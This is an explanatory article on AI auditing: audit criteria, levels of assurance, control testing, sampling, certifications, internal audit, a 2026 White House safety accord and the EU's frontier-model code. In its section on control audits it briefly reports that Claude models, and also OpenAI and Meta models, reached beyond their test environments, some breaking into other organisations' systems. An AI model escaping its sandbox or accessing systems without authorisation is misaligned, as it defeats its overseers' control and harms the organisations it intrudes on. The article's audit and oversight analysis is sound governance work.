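# The scope of AI audits: internal controls, risk management, outside impact and systemic risk

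## What an AI audit is and the three levels it can cover

An AI audit is an independent examination of an AI system, or of the organisation that builds or uses it. The auditor compares evidence with stated criteria, such as a law, a technical standard or a company's own promises, and reports a conclusion. Regulators use AI audits to check compliance with the law, and companies use them to find faults in their own products. Researchers and campaigners also audit systems from outside, often without the maker's consent, to expose harm.

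AI auditing draws on several older practices. Mökander's *Auditing of AI* (2023) dates modern financial auditing to 1844, when the British Parliament required company directors to give investors audited accounts. In the 1980s financial auditors began to examine whether a company's processes kept its risks down, as well as checking past transactions. IT auditors did similar work on computer systems, and AI auditors who study an organisation's procedures follow their tradition. In social science, by contrast, an "audit study" is a field experiment, often designed to detect discrimination. In one from 2004, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements with similar invented CVs under different names, and the CVs with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names.

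In a hypothetical example, a software vendor sells a CV-screening product. The product runs on a general-purpose AI model (one that can do many different kinds of task), which the vendor licenses from another company. The product scores each application against the job description, and recruiters mostly interview the applicants with high scores. Ten large employers in one city use it.

### Criteria, evidence and conclusion

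*Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines audit criteria as the requirements against which an auditor compares evidence. They can come from a law, a contract, an industry standard or the audited organisation's own policy. Audit evidence consists of verifiable records, statements of fact and other information relevant to the criteria. The auditor compares the evidence with the criteria to produce findings, each of which records whether the organisation met a requirement. The auditor reaches a conclusion after considering all the findings together with the purpose of the audit.

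Suppose the vendor's policy requires a manager to approve every new version of the CV product. The policy is the criterion and the approval log is evidence. A version released without approval is a finding. The conclusion is the auditor's judgment of whether the vendor followed its policy over the year, and one missing approval may or may not be enough to show that it didn't.

People often use "audit" to mean an evaluation or an impact assessment, both of which can supply evidence for an audit. An evaluation tests what an AI model or system can do or tends to do. For example, an engineer might measure how often the CV product misreads a date of employment. The evaluation becomes part of an audit when someone independent judges the result against a criterion, such as a maximum error rate in the sales contract. An impact assessment is a structured study of how a system affects people, made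 before or during its use and often written by the organisation responsible for the system. European law requires large online platforms to assess their own risks, and separately requires an independent auditor to examine their compliance every year.

The gap between evaluation and audit matters most for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for outside auditors with secure access to non-public information to verify developers' safety and security claims, and to judge their systems and practices against relevant standards. It warns of "abstraction errors", in which someone tests one component and draws a conclusion about the whole. A model may do well in a test and still cause harm because the company stores it insecurely, or because staff use a more dangerous version that customers never see.

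### Who carries out the audit

Auditors classify audits by the examiner's relation to the organisation being examined. In a first-party or internal audit, the organisation examines itself, usually through a team that reports to the board and is independent of the managers it checks. In a second-party audit, the examiner is someone with an interest in the organisation, typically a customer. For example, one of the ten employers might inspect the vendor before renewing its contract. In a third-party audit, the examiner is an independent outside body, such as a certification firm or a government agency.

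Internal and external auditors both have drawbacks. Internal auditors know the organisation and can see confidential material, but Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, point out that outsiders do not regard their work as independent and rarely get to see the results. External auditors have more credibility but usually less access, and they may not be independent either, since the company being audited often chooses and pays them. Mökander reports the objections that audits commissioned by technology providers are not independent enough and that, without agreed standards, a company's claim that its system has passed an audit is hard to check.

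### Assurance and suitable criteria

Assurance is the degree of confidence that an auditor's conclusion gives. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's standard for subjects other than past financial accounts, allows an auditor to offer two degrees of it. For reasonable assurance, the auditor gathers enough evidence to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low, and then states an opinion, for example, that the vendor followed its release policy. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, accepts a higher risk of error, and states only that nothing came to their attention to suggest that the vendor had broken its policy. This is weaker evidence of compliance, because an auditor who looks in fewer places has fewer chances to notice a breach, but it must still raise the reader's confidence by more than a trivial amount. For frontier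 AI, Brundage and colleagues propose a separate scale of four AI Assurance Levels.

An auditor cannot make up for a lack of usable criteria by doing more work. Before accepting an assignment under the IAASB standard, an auditor must therefore determine that the criteria are "suitable", which means relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, explains that without suitable criteria, readers can interpret a conclusion however they like. In its example, one person might measure customer satisfaction by the number of complaints resolved and another by repeat purchases, and the same company could do well on one measure and poorly on the other.

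Claims about AI often run into this difficulty. One auditor might test the claim that the CV product is fair by comparing the shares of men and women who reach an interview. Another might compare how often the product wrongly rejects qualified men and qualified women. Both could do careful work and reach opposite conclusions. "Fair" on its own therefore fails the test of reliability, which requires that similarly qualified auditors in similar circumstances get reasonably consistent results. For this reason, Ema, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance*, ask the parties to agree on a definition of fairness before the audit starts.

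A law can define what an audit must measure. New York City's Local Law 144 requires a yearly independent bias audit of automated hiring tools, and the city's regulator requires auditors to compare success rates by sex and by race or ethnicity, separately and in combination. Different auditors with the same data should therefore get similar figures. But an auditor who calculates only the required figures could miss discrimination by age or disability.

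Many laws are vaguer than this. Under ICAEW's test, a law is probably too vague to serve as the criterion by itself if two materially different accounts of the same facts could both count as properly prepared under it. Management then has to write down how it has interpreted the law, and the auditor gives an opinion against the law and the interpretation together. This solves the problem of vagueness, but it also lets the company help set the criterion it is judged against, so the auditor has to check carefully whether the interpretation is neutral.

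If the criteria are unsuitable and cannot be fixed, an auditor who follows the IAASB standard must decline the work unless the law requires it, and even then may not describe the result as an audit under that standard. An auditor who discovers the problem partway through must consider withdrawing. An auditor who continues must issue a qualified conclusion, an adverse conclusion or a disclaimer, which states that the auditor will not or cannot reach a conclusion. Offering limited assurance instead doesn't solve the problem, because both levels of assurance require suitable criteria. These duties bind only auditors who claim to follow the standard, and anyone can call their work an "AI audit" without claiming to do so.

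### Three levels of scope

The scope of an audit is the activities, parts of the organisation and period of time it covers. For AI, the scope can be set at three levels.

At the organisation level, an audit covers internal controls and risk management. An internal control is a rule, check or mechanism that keeps an activity within set limits, such as the vendor's requirement that new versions be approved. Risk management is the wider process of identifying and analysing risks, deciding which to accept and which to reduce, and monitoring them afterwards. The auditor asks whether the organisation has sound arrangements for controlling its AI risks and whether its staff follow them. For example, an auditor of the vendor would ask whether anyone rechecks the CV product when the supplier changes the underlying model.

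An audit at the impact level examines what the system does to users and to other people outside the organisation. The unit of analysis is the system in use together with the people it affects. In the CV case, those people are mainly the applicants, who neither bought the product nor chose to deal with it. The auditor asks whether equally qualified applicants from different groups have the same chance of an interview. Good procedures at the vendor make equal chances more likely, but do not show whether applicants have them.

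At the systemic level, the auditor asks whether AI adds to risk for a whole market or society, and often studies a set of organisations within it. Each of the ten employers might use the CV product carefully and mistakenly reject only a modest share of applicants. But if all ten reject the same people, those people lose access to a large part of the city's job market. No employer can tell from its own files whether this is happening, or whether one fault in the shared model could harm hiring decisions at all ten at once.

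Mökander divides AI audits into process-oriented ones, which examine a provider's governance and quality management, and technology-oriented ones, which examine the properties of the system, typically by feeding it inputs and observing the outputs. Process-oriented audits can reveal why a system goes wrong, but they need the provider's cooperation. Outsiders can run many technology-oriented audits without permission. He argues that researchers working on the two types seldom communicate, and that auditors should combine both types in a single procedure that also covers how AI systems affect users, societies and the natural environment over time. The three levels build on that proposal, though they do not match his two types one for one. Test results can be relevant to any level. They may show that a control fails, that a group of applicants suffers, or that ten employers make the same mistakes.

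A good result at one level does not guarantee a good result at another. *The argument for holistic AI audits*, an article by staff of a company that sells such audits, gives two examples. An employer could adjust applicants' scores by race or sex until the outcomes looked balanced. An audit of outcomes alone would find nothing wrong, although US federal civil rights law forbids the adjustment. In the second example, an auditor who reads only policies and procedures may approve a well-meant safeguard that does not work. The company has a commercial interest in broader audits, but neither example depends on trusting it.

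### Three meanings of "systemic risk"

The systemic level needs extra care because laws and regulators use "systemic risk" in three ways.

Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act and the accompanying definition, a systemic risk is one that is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. It must significantly affect the EU market, either through the model's reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the chain of companies that build on the model. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps.

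The EU's Digital Services Act covers hosting services, marketplaces and online platforms in general, but its duties on systemic risk fall only on platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. As CMPF, a research centre on media pluralism, notes, the act contains no definition of systemic risk. Instead it has a list of four areas that companies must assess:

- the spread of illegal content
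- harm to fundamental rights
- harm to civic debate, elections and public security
- harm connected with gender-based violence, public health, well-being and the protection of minors

Financial regulators first used the term "systemic risk" for banks and markets. EU financial law treats it as the risk of a disruption in the financial system that could seriously damage the internal market and the real economy, according to *Main concepts*, a glossary from Luxembourg's central bank (BCL). The book chapter *Systemic Risk and the Financial System* sets out two models of how this happens. In the "domino" model, one institution's failure brings down others, and in the "tsunami" model, a single shock hits many institutions at once.

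| | EU AI Act | Digital Services Act | Financial regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | Capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models | Design and use of very large platforms and search engines | Links and shared weaknesses among institutions |
| Harm in view | Large-scale harm to the EU market, the public or society | Harm in four listed areas | Disruption of finance that damages the wider economy |
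| What regulators examine | One model and its provider | One service and its provider | The financial system and the institutions in it |

Both EU digital laws place duties on individual companies, however widely the harm may spread. Financial regulators also look at what happens between companies, and they have begun to consider AI in that work. In December 2025, a scientific committee of the ESRB, the EU's board for monitoring systemic risk in finance, found that five of the 11 features of AI it examined might significantly amplify such risk. One is model uniformity, meaning that many firms rely on similar models.

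The CV case best fits the financial meaning of systemic risk, although no bank is involved, because the ten employers share a weakness of the kind that financial regulators look for. The Digital Services Act's list does not apply, since the product is not a platform with 45 million users. The AI Act's systemic-risk rules might cover the underlying model, but those duties would fall on the model's maker. The act separately classes hiring systems as "high-risk". That label applies to individual systems and carries its own requirements, regardless of how many employers in a city use the same one. An auditor who wanted to give an opinion on the shared weakness would first have to find a suitable criterion for how much shared error is acceptable in a city's job market.

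## Records, interviews and tests of internal controls

An auditor working at the organisation level reads records, interviews staff and tests controls. These methods come mostly from financial auditing. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires managers of public companies to report every year on the controls that keep their accounts accurate, and at larger companies an outside auditor must also give an opinion on those controls. AI auditors take much the same steps to examine controls over models.

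### From a risk to a reported finding

The auditor starts by matching risks with controls. One risk at the CV vendor is that a faulty new version will reject qualified applicants, and the control against it is the rule that a manager must approve every version. Auditors usually list such pairs in a table, along with the person responsible for each control and the evidence it should leave. A risk with no control is a gap that the auditor can report before testing anything. Expert reviewers judge whether the company listed the right risks.

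Next, the auditor tests the design of each control by asking whether it would work if everyone followed it. A common method is the walkthrough, in which the auditor follows one release from the programmer's first change to the live product. A walkthrough at the vendor might show that managers approve versions without seeing any test results. It might also show that the approval rule covers only versions the vendor releases. If the supplier of the underlying model changed that model, the product could change without anyone's approval, even if staff followed the rule.

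If a control's design is sound, the auditor tests whether staff followed it throughout the period. The amount of testing depends on how often the control runs. A quarterly review of who has access to a system produces only four records a year, so the auditor may read them all. A manager's approval of each release may produce hundreds, so the auditor takes a sample. If software automatically blocks unapproved releases, the auditor can test the block once or twice and then check that nobody switched it off during the year.

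The auditor then grades any deficiencies. Financial auditors in the US use three grades: deficiency, significant deficiency and material weakness. A material weakness means there is a reasonable possibility that a material error in the accounts would get past the controls. An error is material if it could influence the decisions of people who rely on the accounts. The grade depends on which errors could have got past the controls, so a company can have a material weakness in a year when its accounts were correct. The auditor also considers whether another control would have caught the problem. AI auditors have no equally settled threshold. Someone auditing the CV vendor would have to decide how many wrongly rejected applicants make a weakness material.

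Finally, the auditor reports the controls they tested, the period covered, the criteria used, any deviations they found, and their conclusions. A reader who skips the scope description can easily mistake an opinion on five controls for one on the whole company.

### The COSO framework

Controls also depend on one another. An approval rule does little good if the manager never hears about failed tests. For this reason, auditors of financial controls usually judge the whole system against a framework from COSO, a committee sponsored by five American accounting and finance bodies. COSO issued the framework in 1992 and updated it in 2013. According to Regulatory Council's *COSO Internal Control-Integrated Framework*, a glossary entry, the current edition has 17 principles under five components. Each component has an obvious counterpart in AI work:

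- The control environment is the authority, responsibilities and attitudes that leaders establish. At an AI developer, the auditor might ask whether the head of safety can delay a launch, and whether that has ever happened.
- Risk assessment is the process of working out what could go wrong. The CV vendor should repeat it when the supplier changes the underlying model.
- Control activities are the checks themselves, such as release approval or a limit on who can copy a model.
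- Information and communication covers whether people learn what they need to know. A tester who finds a fault needs a way to reach the person who approves the release.
- Monitoring activities are checks that the other components still work, including internal audits.

COSO's framework can miss harm that AI does to people outside the organisation. Governance Authority's glossary entry *Internal Control* describes internal control as a process that gives reasonable, rather than absolute, assurance that an organisation will meet its objectives for operations, reporting and legal compliance. Because these objectives are the organisation's own, harm to job applicants counts only if the vendor has made fair treatment one of its aims or the law requires it. An auditor could therefore correctly find that the vendor's internal controls are effective while learning little about what happens to applicants.

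### Five ways to gather evidence

Inspection means examining records, files or equipment. To test release sign-off, the auditor picks a release, finds the approval, and checks who gave it and whether they gave it before the launch. An automatic timestamp is better evidence than a date typed on a form, which staff can fill in afterwards. A reliable record can show that a manager clicked "approve", but not whether the manager read the test results.

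Observation means watching people work. It suits controls on access to model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model, so a developer might require two people to authorise each download. The auditor can watch an engineer try to download the weights without a second person's authorisation and check whether the system blocks the download. However, observation covers only a few minutes, and people tend to be more careful when an auditor is in the room.

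Inquiry, which means asking people questions, is useful for controls that leave patchy records, such as the escalation of incidents to senior managers. The auditor might ask testers what they did the last time they found a serious fault, ask the managers what they heard, and compare the answers. In September 2026 the *New York Times* reported that staff concerns about the security of OpenAI's models had gone unheeded for months before a breach at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Duball recounts in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the newspaper had seen company emails in which executives called for faster testing. An auditor who read only a company's escalation policy would probably miss a problem like this, but interviews with staff might reveal it. Still, people can misremember or mislead, so auditors do not accept inquiry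 alone as proof that a control operated.

Confirmation means getting a fact directly from an outside party. Suppose the vendor keeps a log of every change to the CV product, including changes to the underlying model. The auditor can ask the model's supplier for its own list of changes and look for any missing from the vendor's log. The supplier should reply directly to the auditor so that the vendor cannot edit the answer.

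Re-performance means carrying out the control again. If the vendor tests each version before release, the auditor can rerun the test on an old version and compare the result with the one on file. To check change logging, the auditor can make a harmless change in a copy of the system and see whether it appears in the log. Re-performance often gives the strongest evidence of the five methods, but it takes time and skill. Many AI models give slightly different answers each time they run, so the auditor has to decide beforehand how close the new result must be to the old one.

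### What a clean sample shows

Suppose the vendor released 1,200 versions of its product last year, most of them small updates. The auditor draws 59 at random and finds that a manager approved every one. If the true share of releases without approval is *p*, then the probability of finding no deviations in a sample of *n* is approximately (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For a deviation rate of 5% and a sample of 59, this is

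0.95<sup>59</sup> ≈ 0.048.

If one release in 20 lacked approval, the chance of finding no unapproved releases in a sample this size would be less than 5%. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true deviation rate is below 5%. A sample of 58 would be slightly too small, since 0.95<sup>58</sup> is about 0.051.

The sample size depends heavily on the deviation rate the auditor will tolerate. With no deviations in the sample, 29 records are enough to rule out a rate of 10% at the same confidence, but ruling out a rate of 1% takes 299. If one of the 59 releases had lacked approval, the auditor could say only that the rate was below about 7.8%. An auditor who wants to allow for one deviation and still rule out a rate of 5% needs to plan a sample of 93. If the auditor instead added records only after a bad result and stopped when the figures looked better, the stated confidence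 would be too high.

Even if a sample of 59 releases contains none that were unapproved, there could be dozens among the full 1,200, because 5% of 1,200 is 60. If 12 releases (1%) lacked approval, the auditor would miss all of them about 55% of the time. One of the 12 could be the version that did the most harm. This matters more in auditing access to a dangerous model, where one failure may be enough to cause serious harm, than in auditing routine payments, where many small errors add up to a modest sum.

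95% confidence means that if a company's rate were 5% or more, the method would clear it at most 5% of the time, not that there is a 95% chance that this vendor's rate is below 5%. An auditor who had good reason to distrust the vendor before drawing the sample should still have more doubt afterwards than an auditor who had none.

The calculation also assumes that every release had an equal chance of selection. If the vendor chose the 59 records, the result would mean very little. Drawing the sample from the approval log would be just as misleading, because the log would omit any version that nobody submitted for approval. The auditor should sample from a separate list, such as the servers' record of what software they ran, and look for each version's approval.

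The approvals the auditor counted may have been careless. If a manager approves everything without reading it, the auditor will still find a deviation rate of zero. Even careful managers may approve a version that treats some applicants unfairly if the tests they rely on do not measure fairness.

### Standards, reports and certificates

An auditor can report on controls in several forms, and companies often advertise them as if they were interchangeable. ISAE 3000, the IAASB standard, is the most general. It governs how an auditor works but contains no list of AI controls, so the criteria must come from elsewhere. For reasonable assurance, the auditor must evaluate the design of the relevant controls over the information under audit and establish that the company has put them in place. For limited assurance, the auditor need only consider the process the company used to prepare the information.

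SOC 2 is an American type of report, written by a licensed accounting firm, on the controls of companies that provide services to others, such as cloud storage. It always covers security and can also cover availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. In a type 1 report, the firm gives an opinion on whether the controls were suitably designed on a given date. In a type 2 report, it also gives an opinion on whether they operated effectively over a period, often six to 12 months. Control Institute's *Auditor's Opinion* cautions that the opinion covers only the controls and period under review and does not certify that the company is free from breaches. The CV vendor could have an excellent type 2 report that covers passwords and backups but not how the product scores applicants.

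ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, responsibilities and procedures by which an organisation runs its AI work. To meet the standard, an organisation must assess its AI risks, consider the effects of its systems on individuals and society, carry out internal audits and correct the faults it finds. An outside certification body checks this and issues a certificate, which typically lasts three years, with a shorter check each year. The certificate covers the management system, not the accuracy or fairness of any AI product.

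ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets rules for certification bodies. It covers what their auditors need to know about AI and how long an audit should take, and it adds to older general rules on certifiers' impartiality. National accreditation bodies can check certifiers against these rules. A customer who sees an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has reason to ask who accredited the certifier, because unaccredited firms can also sell certificates.

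All these forms have trouble keeping up with products that change every few weeks. A recent American offering tries to address this with quarterly technical tests of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence, such as issuing refunds to customers. The offering comes from the AICPA, the US accountants' professional body, and AIUC, a company that insures AI agents. It combines a SOC 2 examination with certification under AIUC-1, the standard AIUC developed for agents. Avani Desai, who runs the assurance firm Schellman, considers it promising but points out that better methods do not guarantee credible results if the assessors lack expertise or independence (Desai, 2026, *Schellman CEO*).

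| Form | Issued by | Conclusion covers | Time covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISAE 3000 report | Assurance practitioner | Any subject with suitable criteria | A date or a period |
| SOC 2 type 1 | Licensed accounting firm | Design of controls | One date |
| SOC 2 type 2 | Licensed accounting firm | Design and operation of controls | A past period |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Certification body | AI management system | Typically three years, with yearly checks |
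| SOC 2 with AIUC-1 | Accounting firm and certifier | Controls, plus technical tests of AI agents | SOC 2 date or period, with agent tests every quarter |

### Internal audit and the three lines

An internal audit team works inside a company all year, whereas an outside auditor is usually there for only a few weeks. In *AGI labs need an internal audit function* (2023), the legal scholar Jonas Schuett argues that companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks) should have such a team. He uses "internal audit" narrowly, to mean the continual assessment of a company's risk management by a team that reports to the board, rather than any check that employees make on a model.

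The "three lines" model is a common way of dividing responsibility for risk. The first line is the staff who build and run the product and manage its risks. The second line is the risk, security and compliance specialists who set rules for those staff and challenge their decisions. The third line is internal audit, which checks the work of both groups. At the CV vendor, a product manager would approve new versions, a risk officer would decide which tests each version must pass, and an internal auditor would check whether the approvals took place and whether the tests were adequate.

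Schuett's main argument is that internal audit would keep the board better informed about risk. Many directors work part-time and depend on executives for information, and the executives may have reasons to play down risks. A head of research, for example, might benefit professionally from launching a new model. A chief risk officer can tell the board how high the risk is, and the head of internal audit can tell it how far to trust that estimate. Schuett adds that an internal audit team could help a company find failures in its risk management before anyone gets hurt, give whistleblowers someone to approach, and show outsiders that the company follows good practice.

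Schuett cites a survey of 51 experts in which 86% agreed that companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic should have an internal audit team. Most public companies already had one in 2023, but public information suggested that these three did not. The survey shows that experts supported the idea, but not that it works, and Schuett acknowledges that there is little empirical evidence for the benefits. He also warns that internal audit costs money, slows work down and depends on the ability of the people who do it. Internal auditors are also employees, and a direct line to the board protects them less if the founder dominates the board.

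In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) found that outside checks on frontier developers mostly covered narrow technical matters, such as whether a model has a particular dangerous ability. They found little evidence of assurance about the company as a whole. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI are expected to assign responsibility for this kind of assurance, but they can decide who does the work.

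Gomez and colleagues first divide what the team could examine into models, the technical and organisational systems around them, and governance. Audits of governance and the surrounding systems examine the organisation's controls, while an audit of a model mainly evaluates the model's behaviour.

| Subject | What the auditor checks | How quickly the assurance goes out of date | Cost and disruption |
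|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Tests for dangerous abilities, filters that block harmful answers | Quickly, as people find new ways round safeguards | High |
| Surrounding systems | Access to weights, logging, monitoring, incident response | More slowly | Medium |
| Governance | Board oversight, release decisions, escalation | Slowest | Low |

These ratings are the researchers' judgments rather than measurements, but the pattern is plausible. An audit of governance is cheap and stays valid for longer because committees change less often than models do, but it gives the board the least information about what a new model can do. An audit of the model is more direct but does not protect against theft of the weights. Gomez and colleagues suggest that a combined audit would be the most durable, since controls in one area can make up for failures in another, although it would cost the most.

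Companies must also decide who does the work. Insiders have better access and outsiders have more credibility, so Gomez and colleagues see advantages in having an internal head of audit bring in outside specialists. The head can then decide how much confidential material each specialist needs.

Frontier developers have released major models about every 110 days, according to figures cited in the paper, so a company audited once a year would typically release three models between audits. Auditing everything every month would disrupt the work of staff who develop the models and work on safety. The paper therefore favours auditing different controls at different frequencies. For example, a company might review its board committee once a year and check access to model weights continuously.

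The last choice is what the auditors may see. Organisation charts and policies are easy to share, but they show only how a control should work. To find out whether it works that way, auditors need incident records and interviews, and sometimes logs, code and test results. Technical access gives better evidence but creates a new security risk, because a thief could target the auditor. Gomez and colleagues discuss ways to limit this risk, including secure viewing rooms, different levels of access for different auditors, and time-limited access.

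### The White House accord

In 2026 the largest American AI companies promised to have both internal and external audits. On 29 September, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI.) Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should establish:

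1. Internal controls to monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. The risks include cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and companies should also ensure that models do not break into other systems.
2. An internal team to check that the controls are working and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls are working.
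4. An independent committee of the board, which receives reports from the people running the controls and from the internal and external auditors.

The plan resembles the three lines model, with an outside auditor added. It is voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the terms as "police yourselves". Trump called the plan "morally binding", but Duball notes that nobody announced a way to enforce it.

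The accord originally had no deadlines. In early December the White House published dates that the six companies had agreed to, which are listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). (SpaceX is now listed in place of xAI.) By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and should aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. The external auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

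Companies must hire their auditors a month before they need to have minimum standards for the controls, which could cause trouble. An auditor following ISAE 3000 could not properly accept the work without suitable criteria, so the auditor and the company would have to agree on criteria sooner or use an existing standard. The internal team's role is also unclear. Under the accord it checks whether controls work, as internal auditors do, but in the December list it monitors the safety of models, which sounds more like a job for the second line. A team that did both would have to audit its own monitoring.

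Desai's main objection is that the accord does not define who is qualified to do an external audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could both keep their promise with audits of very different quality. One might, for example, hire the same firm that helped design its controls, or agree on a scope that leaves out the biggest risks. Federal News Network's commentary *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) makes a similar case for rules, partly on the grounds that careless auditors can otherwise undercut careful ones. Desai's firm sells accredited audits and would gain from stricter rules, as would the commentary's author. The accord does have the gap Desai describes, but this commercial interest is a reason to examine the particular rules they propose.

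Existing standards could fill part of the gap. ISAE 3000 requires auditors to meet ethical requirements, including independence, and their firms to have a system of quality control. Any of the six companies could write these conditions into its contract. Competence is harder to settle. Desai notes that technical evaluators know how models behave and how people attack them, while professional auditors know how to judge governance, controls and evidence. Neither background is enough to assess everything, so a credible audit would probably need a team with both.

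### How often control audits miss problems

Some evidence from financial auditing suggests that companies often fail to report weaknesses in their internal controls. In *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?* (2012), the accounting researchers Sarah Rice and David Weber studied companies that had corrected their published accounts because of errors linked to control weaknesses. Only a minority had reported those weaknesses at the time, and the share fell over the study period. Companies were less likely to report them if they were larger, needed more outside capital, used a large audit firm or paid more for non-audit services, and more likely to report them if the auditor had put in more effort.

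The study cannot show how often control audits succeed, because its sample leaves out companies that fixed a weakness after an auditor found it and before the accounts went wrong. When a weakness went unreported, managers or auditors may still have known about it and judged it less serious. Either way, a statement that controls are effective gives readers only weak evidence against a serious problem if most companies that turn out to have such a problem made the same statement.

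AI auditors may do worse than financial auditors at first, because their criteria are newer and they have less experience. They may also find it harder to learn from their mistakes. A company that discovers a serious error in its published accounts generally has to correct it publicly, but an applicant the CV product wrongly rejects may never find out.

Recent incidents at AI developers show why the scope of an audit matters. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI and Anthropic as companies that publicise security certifications such as SOC 2 and ISO. In 2026, according to Mascellino, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems without authorisation after reaching the internet from test environments. OpenAI and Meta also disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments. The auditors may never have examined these environments,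 so the incidents do not show that the certificates were wrong. If the accord's external auditors include test environments, they can test the control on internet access directly by trying to connect from inside a random sample of them.

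## Expert review of a company's risk management

Auditors who test controls usually start from the company's own list of risks, so they can miss a risk that the company left out. Suppose the CV vendor's list covers data theft, outages and bias by sex, and the controls for all three work. If the product also marks down people who took time off work to care for a relative, the auditor's tests will not reveal it, because the vendor didn't list that risk or build a control for it.

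An expert reviewer examines the list and the reasoning behind it. The vendor might have noticed the problem with career breaks but analysed it badly. If the product wrongly rejects 2% of 100,000 applicants for this reason, 2,000 people lose the chance of an interview. A risk officer who thinks about one rejection at a time might still rate the risk as low. The vendor might also have accepted the risk on poor grounds. A sales director who accepts it because a fix would delay a contract has a personal stake in the decision. Unless the vendor set a limit on wrongful rejections beforehand, the director also has nothing to compare the 2,000 rejections with.

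To answer these questions, the reviewer has to know how the product can cause harm and cannot rely on a sampling formula. Two competent reviewers may still disagree, so a useful review includes the reviewer's reasons in enough detail for a reader to check them.

### The EU's procedure for frontier models

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* (2025) sets out a complete procedure for managing the risks of frontier models. It is one of three chapters of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary way for companies to comply with the AI Act. The chapter concerns only the makers of the most advanced models, which its drafters assumed would be five to 15 companies. It uses the AI Act's definition of "systemic risk", so the procedure deals with large-scale harm from one company's model.

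The company first identifies risks. It must always consider four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. It must also look for other risks that fit the AI Act's definition, using what it knows about past incidents and near misses. For each risk, it writes scenarios of how the harm could happen. A reviewer can compare the company's list with incident databases and other developers' lists, and ask about anything missing.

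To analyse a risk, the company gathers background information such as forecasts and expert interviews, tests the model, and maps the ways the model could lead to harm. It then estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, using either numbers or words such as "moderate". Words are harder for a reviewer to challenge because they are compatible with almost any outcome.

Next, the company decides whether the risk is acceptable. For each of the four compulsory risks, it defines measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that the current model has not reached. It must explain why its use of the tiers keeps risk acceptable and add a safety margin, since tests can underestimate a model's abilities and people can get round safeguards. The code contains no maximum probability of catastrophe, so each company in effect writes the criterion for its own model. A company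 could place a tier just above the abilities of the model it hopes to sell next. The reviewer therefore has to judge whether the tiers are appropriate as well as whether the company kept to them.

If a risk is unacceptable, the company must not go ahead until it has added safeguards and assessed the risk again. Depending on the case, it may have to restrict or withdraw the model. The code also requires companies to plan for thieves with roughly the skill of ten experienced professionals, several months to work and a budget of up to €1 million. They must also plan for insiders, including the AI models themselves.

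The code divides responsibility much as the three lines model does. Senior managers who run research or products are responsible for the risks their work creates. The executive who monitors how they manage those risks should not also run research or product development. A board committee oversees the company's risk management.

Finally, the company reports to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. By the time a model goes on sale, the office should have a report explaining why the company considers the risks acceptable and under what conditions its reasoning would no longer hold. The report must include test results, with at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Companies acting in good faith can send the full report up to 15 business days late if they supply an interim one. All companies must update the full report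 when something undermines their reasoning, and generally at least every six months for their most capable models. Serious incidents have separate deadlines for a first report, from two days for major disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to someone's health.

### When the code requires outsiders

The Commission's chapter requires qualified independent evaluators to test a model before its release, in addition to the company's own tests. The evaluators may not depend on the company financially, operationally or through its management. The chapter allows two exceptions. A company can skip outside tests for a risk if the model is at least as safe in that respect as one that has already been through the process. It can also skip them if it searched early and found nobody qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is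 acceptable.

After release, the company must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the model, including its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model again qualifies as similarly safe. The company normally may not delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

All these evaluators study the model's behaviour. The code asks for outside assurance about risk management as a whole only "as appropriate", and companies assess their own frameworks each year. A company could therefore have excellent outside test results and comply with the code without any outside opinion on whether its risk tiers were set at the right level. The AI Office can form its own view from the reports, if it has enough qualified staff to read them critically.

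### Enforcement in the EU as of December 2026

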